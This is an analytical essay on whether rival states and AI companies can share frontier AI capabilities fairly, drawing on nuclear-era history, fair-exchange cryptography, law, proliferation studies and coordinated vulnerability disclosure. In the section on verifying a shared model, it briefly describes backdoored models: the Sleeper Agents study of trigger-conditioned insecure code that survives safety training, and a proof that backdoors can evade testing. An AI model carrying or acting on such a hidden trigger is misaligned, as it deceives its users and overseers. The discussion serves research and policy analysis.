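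Gorbachev doubted Reagan's promise to share missile defense because the United States had declined to make smaller promises, which seems sensible. The system might take decades to build, Reagan had little more than two years left in office, and a later president could have broken the promise. Reagan had also offered to share "benefits," which might have meant protection without the technology behind it. Earlier that afternoon, Reagan had cited the postwar offer of international control of nuclear weapons as proof that the United States did not exploit its lead, but Gorbachev moved on to his next question.

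*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) treats Reagan's offer as apparently sincere and asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it. Reagan would have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from the American military and foreign policy establishment. So Gorbachev might have been right to doubt that the offer would be carried out, even if Reagan meant it. Gorbachev also had less to gain than Reagan supposed. His scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat missile defenses cheaply, and he told Reagan that the Soviet Union did not plan to build such defenses.

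### Locks for other countries' weapons

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration debated giving Pakistan the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code. It decided that it could not, although the technology would seem easy to share, since every country is safer if a rival's weapons are hard to steal or misuse. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the account by David Sanger and William Broad of *The New York Times*, who noted that the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with nuclear security.

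Sanger and Broad gave legal restrictions as one reason. They also reported that Pakistani officials suspected an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for similar help for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. A leader may therefore worry that sharing a safety device will reveal too much to its rival, and the rival may worry that the device could be used against it.

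American scientists found a partial way around both problems when they helped France in the 1970s. They could not legally tell French scientists how to design certain parts of a weapon. Instead, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989, the French described their work, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The United States gave away less this way than it would have by handing over a design, and France did not have to fear a hidden switch in equipment it had built itself. AI companies could help each other with safety techniques in the same way, though repeated hints can eventually reveal a lot.

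### Why neither side can guarantee a fair exchange

The 1946 dispute over who should go first is an example of a general problem that computer scientists call "fair exchange." Suppose two companies want to swap secrets by computer, and each will give up its own only if it gets the other's. In 1980, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed that when two parties sign a contract, no fixed sequence of messages can guarantee a fair exchange without a third party that both trust. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a similar result for digital goods in 1999.

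Neither company has the other's secret before the first message, and both do after the last. Each message gives new information only to the company that receives it, so one company must be able to work out the other's secret first. That company can then stop sending messages before the other learns its secret.

Adding chance to the exchange reduces the advantage of quitting early but doesn't remove it. If two companies could exchange secrets fairly, they could also toss a fair coin at a distance. Each would choose heads or tails at random, then they would swap choices and check whether they match. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that a party can always bias such a toss by quitting at the right moment. Doubling the number of messages can at best roughly halve the bias.

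These results assume that the company that quits faces no consequences afterwards. In practice, rivals that expect to deal with each other for years may cooperate to protect future exchanges. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the threat to end the deal deters both states from cheating. That threat is weakest when what they exchange is powerful enough to make future dealings unnecessary.

#### Handing it over a little at a time

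One workaround is gradual release. If two states exchange goods worth 100 to each in a single step, the one that receives first can gain 100 by cheating. If they exchange 100 pieces worth 1 each, cheating gains only 1, and even a modest interest in continuing the exchange outweighs that. Patches for software flaws can be divided this way, but a model's weights can't, because even most of a model may be useless without the rest.

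The two sides could instead exchange complete but encrypted models and then reveal the keys one binary digit at a time. Each digit halves the number of keys left to try. If one side quits, the other is only one digit behind and can find the remaining digits by trying every possibility, which takes at most twice as much work as it would take the side that quit.

This works well only if both sides have similar computing power. Suppose one side has five times as much and quits just after receiving a digit, when it could try all the remaining keys in a day. The other side would have twice as many keys to try and would work at a fifth of the speed, so it would need ten days. If one side had far more computing power, it could quit earlier and gain months. Before they began, both sides would also need proof that the encrypted files contained the promised models.

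#### Using a third party

Under escrow, each side gives a third party what it has promised, and the third party checks everything and then releases it all at the same time. In a design cryptographers developed in the 1990s, the two sides exchange directly and call on the third party only if one of them stops early.

The authority Baruch proposed was supposed to play a similar role for atomic energy, and the vote of December 1946 suggests why the Soviet Union had little reason to trust it. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have depended on countries that mostly sided with the United States. China and the United States would have the same trouble finding a neutral party they both trust today. Anyone holding both countries' best models would also be a major target for thieves.

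Giving each other access through an interface partly avoids the problem. Each side keeps its own model and can cut off the other as soon as it loses access itself. The side that quits first keeps only the answers it has collected. American and Chinese companies could start such an exchange with much less trust than they would need to swap weights.

### Is it the same model?

Even if both sides deliver on time, neither may be able to tell whether it got what the other promised. A company could weaken the copy it gives a rival, or hide a backdoor in it, meaning a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger the company knows. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

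Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had proved more generally in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing its answers will find. A state that received weights from its main rival would therefore be unwise to let the model run its power grid, however well the model did on tests. Hardware raises the same suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing.

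A generally weakened copy is much easier to detect. An auditor could send the same tasks through the rivals' access and the company's own internal access, without letting the company know which requests were tests. If the internal version solved 80% of tasks and the rivals' version 70%, an auditor who sent 300 tasks through each route would find a statistically significant difference about four times in five. A copy weakened only at hacking would pass unless the auditor tested hacking.

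This test can't reveal a better model that the auditor doesn't know about. Negotiators in the 1940s had the same problem with secret atomic plants. Wu reports that the Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but its proposals virtually ignored undeclared ones. A UN committee acknowledged that searching for secret plants would cause the sharpest conflict between international control and national sovereignty.

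Baruch wanted the rule to be easy to apply, so only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants. An inspector who found any other such plant would not have to work out what its owner intended. An AI agreement could similarly allow frontier models to run only in declared data centers, as Plan A would with its jointly audited sites. Any large undeclared data center would then be a violation. This would make it difficult to hide a new frontier training run, but a company could still use a declared data center for an undisclosed model unless inspectors could see what the chips were doing.

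The receiver also has to know the field well enough to notice what is missing. The consultants of 1946 wanted the United States to disclose enough for other countries to recognize that "no relevant or significant matters have been withheld." But when a UN scientific committee, working mostly from information supplied by the United States, found no technical reason to think control was impossible, the Soviet member called its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional," arguing that the information behind them was incomplete.

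### The same model on unequal computers

Suppose two states do get the same flaw-finding model on the same day, and one can run five times as many copies. The software both depend on has 1,000 flaws that the model can find. The state with fewer copies finds a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. The other does five months' worth of searching in one, so it finds 67% of the flaws in the first month. For simplicity, each state's finds are independent of the other's, and nobody repairs any flaws.

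| Time since release | Flaws the larger state has found | Flaws the smaller state has found | Known only to the larger state | Known only to the smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 672 | 200 | 538 | 66 |
| 3 months | 965 | 488 | 494 | 17 |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 931 | 69 | 0 |

After a month without sharing, the larger state would know of 672 flaws that its rival did not. Sharing would lower this to 538, only a fifth fewer. After a year, sharing would lower it from 1,000 to 69, because the larger state would have run out of flaws to find and the smaller one would have nearly caught up. Equal models therefore give the smaller state little protection at first, when it may feel most threatened.

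The first month could be worse for the smaller state than the table suggests, because copies of one model will tend to find the same flaws first. If the larger state found every flaw that the smaller one did, it would still know 472 others, and the smaller state would have no secret flaws to use in retaliation.

There is no fixed number of discoveries to make, so the difference can keep growing. If five times as many copies make the larger state's AI research only twice as fast, and the two states start level, then after a year the smaller state will be where the larger one was six months earlier. That is about the current gap between American and Chinese public models, so in this example the old gap returns roughly a year after a single act of sharing.

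If the larger state had enough computing power to run 50,000 copies and its rival had enough for 10,000, the larger state would have to give up 40% of its computing power for each to run 30,000. No American government is likely to do this for China. The real imbalance may be larger than five to one, judging by Huawei's small output compared with Nvidia's, although Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

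Companies could carry out the offer more easily, because they can rent out access to their models. A rule could require Anthropic to run as many copies of a model for OpenAI as for its own researchers. The rule would also have to guarantee speed, or Anthropic could technically comply while leaving OpenAI's requests in a long queue.

### Who would have to change the law

A leader can make a sincere offer and still lack the authority to carry it out. In 1944, President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would collaborate fully on atomic energy after the war. According to Wu, Truman told the British in April 1946 that the agreement covered only basic science. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which would have made it illegal to keep the promise as Britain understood it. If Congress would not allow this much sharing with a close ally, Soviet leaders had good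 reason to doubt that it would allow as much with them. Baruch had won the Senate's support by promising to disclose nothing without safeguards and to sign nothing without the consent of Congress.

#### Antitrust law

American AI companies that agree to share models or slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. An agreement to pause development could look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation.

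OpenAI's charter shows how helping a rival can add to the antitrust risk. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, which Section 1 does not cover. But the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

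By the same reasoning, a company that published a model on its own would be fairly safe under antitrust law, but two companies that agreed to release their models on the same date, or to share them in exchange for a pause, would take a greater risk. Existing exceptions help only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from being treated as automatically illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats, which might cover some findings about AI models. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

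Felstead thinks many safety agreements would survive in court, but that legal uncertainty is enough to discourage companies from making them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly for this reason. Felstead suggests that Congress allow temporary limits on output when a specific danger appears, and that the agencies publish new guidelines. In the meantime, companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. A law requiring simultaneous release would probably protect companies better than any of these, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

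#### Export controls

Between states, export law is the larger obstacle. An American company needs a license to send the most advanced chips to China, and sharing controlled technical knowledge with a Chinese citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, before companies had to comply. The government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did with its order on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

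American export rules can favor the least controlled kind of sharing. They generally do not cover technology that is already public, and the 2025 rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. A company could therefore have needed a license to give a model to one Chinese laboratory under strict conditions, but not to publish the same model for the whole world. A government that wanted to trade technology for restraint would have to make supervised transfers easier than unsupervised ones.

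China would have to give permission as well. In 2020, it restricted exports of algorithms that personalize recommendations, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. A reciprocal exchange of AI research could require licenses from both governments, and either could stop granting them partway through.

### What a rival can check most easily

The kinds of release differ greatly in how much trust they require from the receiver.

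| What the giver shares | What the receiver can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and patches | Whether each flaw is real and each patch works | Flaws the giver kept for itself |
| Use through an interface | Whether outsiders and the giver's staff get equally good answers, if an auditor can test both | Better models that the giver has not declared |
| Computing power | How many chips arrive and how fast they run | Possible backdoors; for rented chips, whether access will continue |
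| Weights | How well the model performs on the receiver's own tests | Backdoors, and whether the giver has a stronger version |
| Research methods | Whether they work in a small experiment | Whether a missing step matters only on a large scale |

Findings and patches are the easiest to check, because a competent engineer can confirm each one separately, often within days. They also suit gradual release, since each is useful without the rest, but they do the least to create parity.

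Interface access comes next, if an auditor can compare what insiders and outsiders get. A suspicious government could use weights only for work in which a backdoor would do little harm, even though they look like a more generous offer. Sharing methods avoids the backdoor problem if the receiver trains its own model, but the receiver may spend months and a lot of money before discovering that the methods were incomplete.

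If the leader shares in return for restraint, it also has to check that the rival is holding back. It can watch for large new data centers, but it will struggle to see what the rival's researchers do with the chips they already have. Until it can see that, it has a further reason to offer only interface access or rented computing power, which it can withdraw.

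## Does sharing put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

A state that gives its rival a dangerous AI model adds one more holder, and others may get the model if the rival loses it or passes it on. Sharing could therefore make a disaster more likely even if it calmed both sides. The size of the increase depends on how the danger grows with the number of holders, which differs for accidents, theft and deliberate use.

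### How the danger grows with the number of holders

Every laboratory that runs a dangerous model could lose control of it. If laboratories fail independently, the chance of an accident somewhere is roughly the sum of their individual risks. But laboratories that run the same model may share its flaws, so a failure at one would make failures at the others more likely. Accidents would then happen less often but at several laboratories at once.

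The risk of theft depends mostly on the holder with the weakest security. Suppose one laboratory has a 1% chance each year of having its copy stolen and another has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is 10.9%, nearly all of it from the second laboratory. A holder can also deliberately pass the model to an ally or customer who, like a thief, has made no promises about its use.

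When several actors hold a dangerous capability, whether it is deliberately used depends on the least careful of them, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, which cools the planet for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone and affect everyone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides, and that estimate is probably too optimistic.

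In their model, each holder's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 29% with two holders, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

Holders can reduce the problem by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they take it. Under a further assumption about how often actions are good, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two holders should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. In the example with four holders, this rule would cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to about 9%. But the rule requires each holder to know roughly how many others there are, and all of them to want the same thing. Two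 rival states want different things, so one may knowingly harm the other.

The unilateralist's curse also affects agreements that any one member can block. If a pause in AI development needs the consent of everyone who has frontier AI capabilities, each new holder makes it more likely that someone will wrongly refuse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support so much suspicion of people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection is fair for most decisions but weaker for publishing a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back and one mistake could outweigh many good decisions.

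### How much calm would make up for more holders

Sharing could still reduce the danger if it made each holder less likely to cause a disaster. In an invented example, two racing states each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year, so the chance that at least one does is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). If sharing calms both states enough to lower each one's chance to 2%, the total falls to about 4%. If the technology then spreads to other equally careful holders, the total rises to 9.6% with five holders, and with six it reaches 11.4%, which is higher than before sharing.

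| Each holder's yearly chance of disaster after sharing | Total with two holders | Number of holders at which the total exceeds 9.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.8% | 3 |
| 3% | 5.9% | 4 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 6 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 11 |

Halving each holder's risk allows roughly twice as many holders for the same total risk. But the newcomers may be less careful than the original two. If each newcomer's risk were 5% while the original two stayed at 2%, the total would pass 9.75% with the fourth holder.

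A large number of holders can be dangerous even if almost all of them are harmless. If 10,000 people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 9.5%, about the same as for the two racing states.

The answer therefore depends on how much sharing calms each holder and how far the capabilities spread. The example also assumes that the second state would have the technology even if the first didn't share it.

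### What happened when countries shared nuclear technology

The history of nuclear technology is the best evidence of how far shared capabilities spread. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, a program through which the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. From 1955, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the United States trained foreign scientists and declassified thousands of reports, including some on plutonium processing.

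*Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2005) describes how Canada and the United States supplied India with reactors and reprocessing technology. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion."

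Foreign help did not create India's interest in a bomb. In *India and the NPT*, Weiss quotes Prime Minister Nehru as saying in 1948 that India should develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but that if it were compelled to use it for other purposes, pious sentiments would not stop it. Homi Bhabha, who led the program, told a colleague that India must have the capability. Foreign help probably made the bomb faster and cheaper to build, but India might well have built one without it.

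Atoms for Peace also helped create the means of controlling nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association counts India, Israel and Pakistan among the countries that diverted American help to military uses. But it also credits the program with producing the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspections of civilian plants and the norm against spreading nuclear weapons. Countries that received help had more reason to let inspectors in than they would have had without it.

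#### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that seems innocent, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof." Iran, for example, secretly practiced reprocessing from 1988 to 1992 with fuel it had irradiated in a research reactor that the United States supplied in the 1960s, according to Fuhrmann's post for the Council on Foreign Relations.

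However, an agreement may not lead to much technology. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller instead compared countries that had a power reactor, working or under construction, with countries that did not.

| | No power reactor | Power reactor working or under construction |
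|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb, from 1954 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

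The first row gives Fuhrmann only weak support, because 0.51% of Miller's 780 observations is just four weapons programs. One of them was Iran's, which began while work on its reactor had stopped, and without Iran the difference is no longer close to statistically significant. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After allowing for that, Miller finds that they had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons program, an effect too small to distinguish from chance, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven.

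Miller's data include too few weapons programs to rule out a moderate effect, but they count against a large one. Twenty-eight countries had reactor programs and never pursued a bomb.

Miller suggests that reactors restrain the countries that own them. Reactors give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch, and most run on fuel that only about a dozen countries make, so a country caught building a bomb could lose its electricity supply. The table partly supports this explanation, since American agencies were less likely to miss a weapons program in a country with reactors. But the agencies exaggerated nearly half of the time, and countries often consider a preventive attack because they overestimate a rival's progress.

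#### Help with the bomb itself

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, but not ordinary reactors. Twelve countries received it, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000.

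Sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, or about eightfold. Kroenig then matched countries that had received help with similar ones that had not, and found an increase of more than 1,200%. Among countries that were already trying to build a bomb, the increase was 338%.

These estimates are very imprecise because they depend on three countries. Given the margin of error Kroenig reports, the true figure for the 711% increase could plausibly be anywhere from about twice the risk to 28 times the risk. The estimates may also reflect which countries suppliers chose to help. Kroenig found in other work that suppliers tend to help countries with which they share an enemy, and a country with a dangerous enemy already has a reason to want the bomb. Matching can account for rivalries recorded in a database but not for how badly a government wanted the weapon.

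In a review of Kroenig's work, the historian Wellerstein points out that the definition also leaves out British participation in the Manhattan Project, though the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb. Including it would strengthen Kroenig's conclusion. But eight of the 12 recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, still have no nuclear weapons.

Kroenig's history of who helped whom is harder to dismiss than his percentages. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s. Pakistan, through the scientist A. Q. Khan, then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union had not agreed to arm Pakistan or North Korea, and had fallen out with China long before China helped Pakistan.

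These studies suggest that the danger depends heavily on what a country shares. Help with the hardest steps toward a nuclear bomb probably does spread bombs, and recipients pass that help on. Power reactors that need foreign fuel seem much less dangerous, partly because the supplier can stop deliveries. An AI developer has similar leverage if it offers access to a model through an interface, but not if it publishes the weights.

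### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the first careful study of the subject. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research in public, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Bostrom examined what would happen if developers promptly released all their code and ideas.

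The main danger it describes is that openness would bring more competitors close to the frontier. Suppose a team has a working superintelligent AI but needs six more months to make it safe. A team with a long lead can take that time, but one with many close rivals would lose its lead to someone less careful by waiting. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if safety measures slow the AI down. A leader might accept an AI that runs at a hundredth of the speed for a while, but only if nobody else is about to launch a faster one.

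Bostrom also rejects the idea that many AIs would keep each other in check. If different developers start from the same code, their systems may all have the same flaw. And if a future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, its use becomes more likely as more independent groups get it.

But Bostrom also gives a version of the argument for simultaneous release. He argues that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race. A habit of openness could make that expectation believable.

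The two arguments are hard to combine. Openness adds little risk while dangerous AI is far away, because whatever a company publishes would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. The risk grows as dangerous AI gets closer. A developer could therefore start open and close later, but then rivals would have no reason to believe its promise to share. Openness can reassure rivals only if the developer can't easily abandon it, even when sharing is most dangerous. Bostrom thinks developers can avoid this dilemma for safety techniques, because they should share those in any case.

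The leading American companies did start open and close later, so their early openness reassured nobody. The most capable open models now come from companies behind the leaders, especially in China. Bostrom's 2017 paper lists code, science and data among the things a developer could share, but it does not list trained weights separately, though they can now be worth more than any of these. The paper also does not consider that a rival might copy much of a closed model by using it.

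### How AI spreads without an agreement

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1 on many tests. By mid-2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests.

Capabilities also spread beyond companies with data centers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run open models as good as the world's best models had been six to 12 months earlier. The largest open models still need far more hardware, so a new capability seems to reach well-equipped organizations first and hobbyists some months later.

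Distillation can improve a model more than training it by trial and error. DeepSeek tried both methods on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics contest when it learned by trial and error, and 73% when it learned from R1's worked solutions instead. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its distilled models, but researchers at Stanford and elsewhere showed in early 2025 that far fewer could be enough. They trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview at competition mathematics. The open model was already good, however, so the examples may mostly have taught it to use abilities it had.

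In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an "industrial" scale. China rejected the accusation.

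The accusers have an interest in tighter restrictions on Chinese companies. Records of accounts and questions can also show that someone collected answers, but not how much the resulting model improved. Still, if 1,000 good examples can teach a model a useful skill, a company would struggle to stop every attempt to collect them without also shutting out honest customers.

A rival can gain only so much by copying a model's outputs. Kimi K3, which may have been partly distilled, was still clearly behind the best American models at hacking. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains most of what a student model needs, but finding and exploiting a new software flaw may take hundreds of failed attempts. A rival would have to pay for those attempts and get past the developer's safeguards to record them.

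### Sharing what would spread anyway

The objection that sharing puts the technology in more hands is weaker if the technology would soon spread anyway. In the invented example, each racing state had a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a year. Suppose the follower doesn't have the technology yet. If the leader keeps it to itself, only the leader can cause a disaster until the follower catches up. If the leader shares it, both can from the first day, so sharing has to calm them enough to offset the added risk. The sooner the follower would have caught up without sharing, the smaller that added risk is.

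The table shows the first-year result, assuming nobody else gets the technology. The last column uses Gan's assumption that each month of head start raises a company's odds of winning the prize by about 8%.

| When the follower would catch up anyway | Chance of disaster in the first year without sharing | Sharing reduces it only if each state's chance falls below | Improvement in the leader's odds that sharing removes |
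|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 9.0% | 4.6% | About 17% |
| After 6 months | 7.4% | 3.8% | About 60% |
| After 12 months | 5.0% | 2.5% | About 150% |

If the follower is only two months behind, sharing adds little risk, and a small increase in caution would make up for it. But such a short lead is worth little, so giving it up would probably not make either side much calmer. If the gap is a year, sharing removes a much larger reason to race, but it is worthwhile only if it halves each state's risk. The current gap between the United States and China is closest to the middle row.

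What the follower does with a shared model could matter more than how far it trails the leader. If an American company gave a model's weights to a competitor that publishes weights, as Moonshot AI does, the number of holders would go from two to thousands. An agreement to share weights would therefore need a ban on publishing them, and Chinese companies that win customers by publishing would have to accept it. A leader that offered access through an interface would not need such a ban, though the rival could still distill the model and publish the copy.

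Sharing some capabilities also adds more danger than sharing others. When rivals can easily distill a skill, such as competition mathematics, most of those who gain it through sharing would soon have had it anyway. Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws seems to spread more slowly, so sharing it gives rivals and thieves more that they could not otherwise get. Rivals also have the most reason to fear this kind of capability when they lack it themselves.

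## Telling rivals about a shared weakness at the same time

Competing companies already share dangerous knowledge about software flaws at the same time, a practice security specialists call coordinated disclosure. When a researcher finds a flaw in software that many companies use, the companies usually hear about it privately, fix their products in secret and announce the flaw together. Few other forms of simultaneous release are routine among rivals, and this one has sometimes included companies from rival states.

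### How an embargo works

For a flaw that affects several companies, the process usually goes as follows:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works out which other products share it. The maker or the coordinator then tells those companies too.
3. They agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody mentions the flaw publicly, and on the date it ends.
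4. Each company writes and tests its own patch.
5. On the agreed date, the companies release their patches and the finder describes the flaw.

People who find flaws set deadlines because a company might otherwise leave a flaw unrepaired for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that customers can install the patch. Flaws reported to a mailing list for distributors of the Linux operating system can stay secret for at most 14 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, advises companies to use a coordinator when a flaw affects many of them, and to be ready to publish early if details leak.

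The common date matters because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then build an attack that exploits it. A company that patched first would protect its own customers but expose those of companies that hadn't yet patched. Coordinated disclosure also avoids the problem of fair exchange, since no company has to give up a secret to receive the warning.

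Some developers still release patches before the agreed date. In 2017, the makers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, released a patch for a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption about seven weeks early. Mathy Vanhoef, who found the flaw, had allowed this as a compromise and came to regret it. He announced that OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of the embargo. This resembles the threat that enforces Stafford and Trager's bargain, and it is believable because researchers will keep finding flaws.

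If the details of a shared weakness leak early, anyone who hasn't fixed it yet is exposed to attack. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to send internet users to fake websites by exploiting a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Engineers from competing companies met secretly at Microsoft and released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky wanted to withhold the details for another month while internet providers installed the patches, but a security firm accidentally published the details after 13 days. Working attack code appeared within days, while many networks were still unprotected.

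### Embargoes that include a rival state's companies

In June 2017, a Google researcher told Intel and other chipmakers about two flaws that became known as Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws let one program read another's data, including passwords. Most computers in use had at least one of them. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, whose code is public, and the news came out six days early.

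Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told the US government. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of them from the news. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws.

Intel had a practical reason to include Chinese companies. Lenovo sells computers worldwide, and Alibaba rents out machines on which many customers share a chip. Leaving them out would have exposed their customers, many of them outside China, when the flaws became public. But a former National Security Agency (NSA) employee told the newspaper that the Chinese government almost certainly knew about Intel's conversations. Alibaba said the suggestion that it had passed on the information was baseless, and the newspaper found no evidence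 that anyone had misused it.

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. It also bars anyone from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares its reports with bodies that include China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft thought the reporting requirement had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws, though it could not see what the ministry did with any particular report.

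Nearly three months after the rule took effect, an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The engineer followed international practice and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In December, the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. The rule's 48-hour duty applies to providers of the affected product, and others who find flaws are only encouraged to report them. The penalty therefore gave Chinese researchers a reason to tell the state even when the rule did not require it.

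A Western company that tells a Chinese supplier about a security flaw now has to assume that the Chinese government will know two days later. It could exclude Chinese companies, but then attackers would learn of the flaw from other companies' patches while the Chinese companies were still unpatched. Telling the US government at the same time would remove China's head start, but both governments could then use the flaw until the disclosure embargo ended.

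### When a government keeps the flaw

A government that finds a flaw may prefer to leave it unrepaired so that it can spy on a rival. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies and several departments, including Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The other agencies have five working days to accept the submitting agency's recommendation or object to it.

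The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. If the agencies can't agree, they vote, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the product's maker should normally be told within seven working days. Each year, the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

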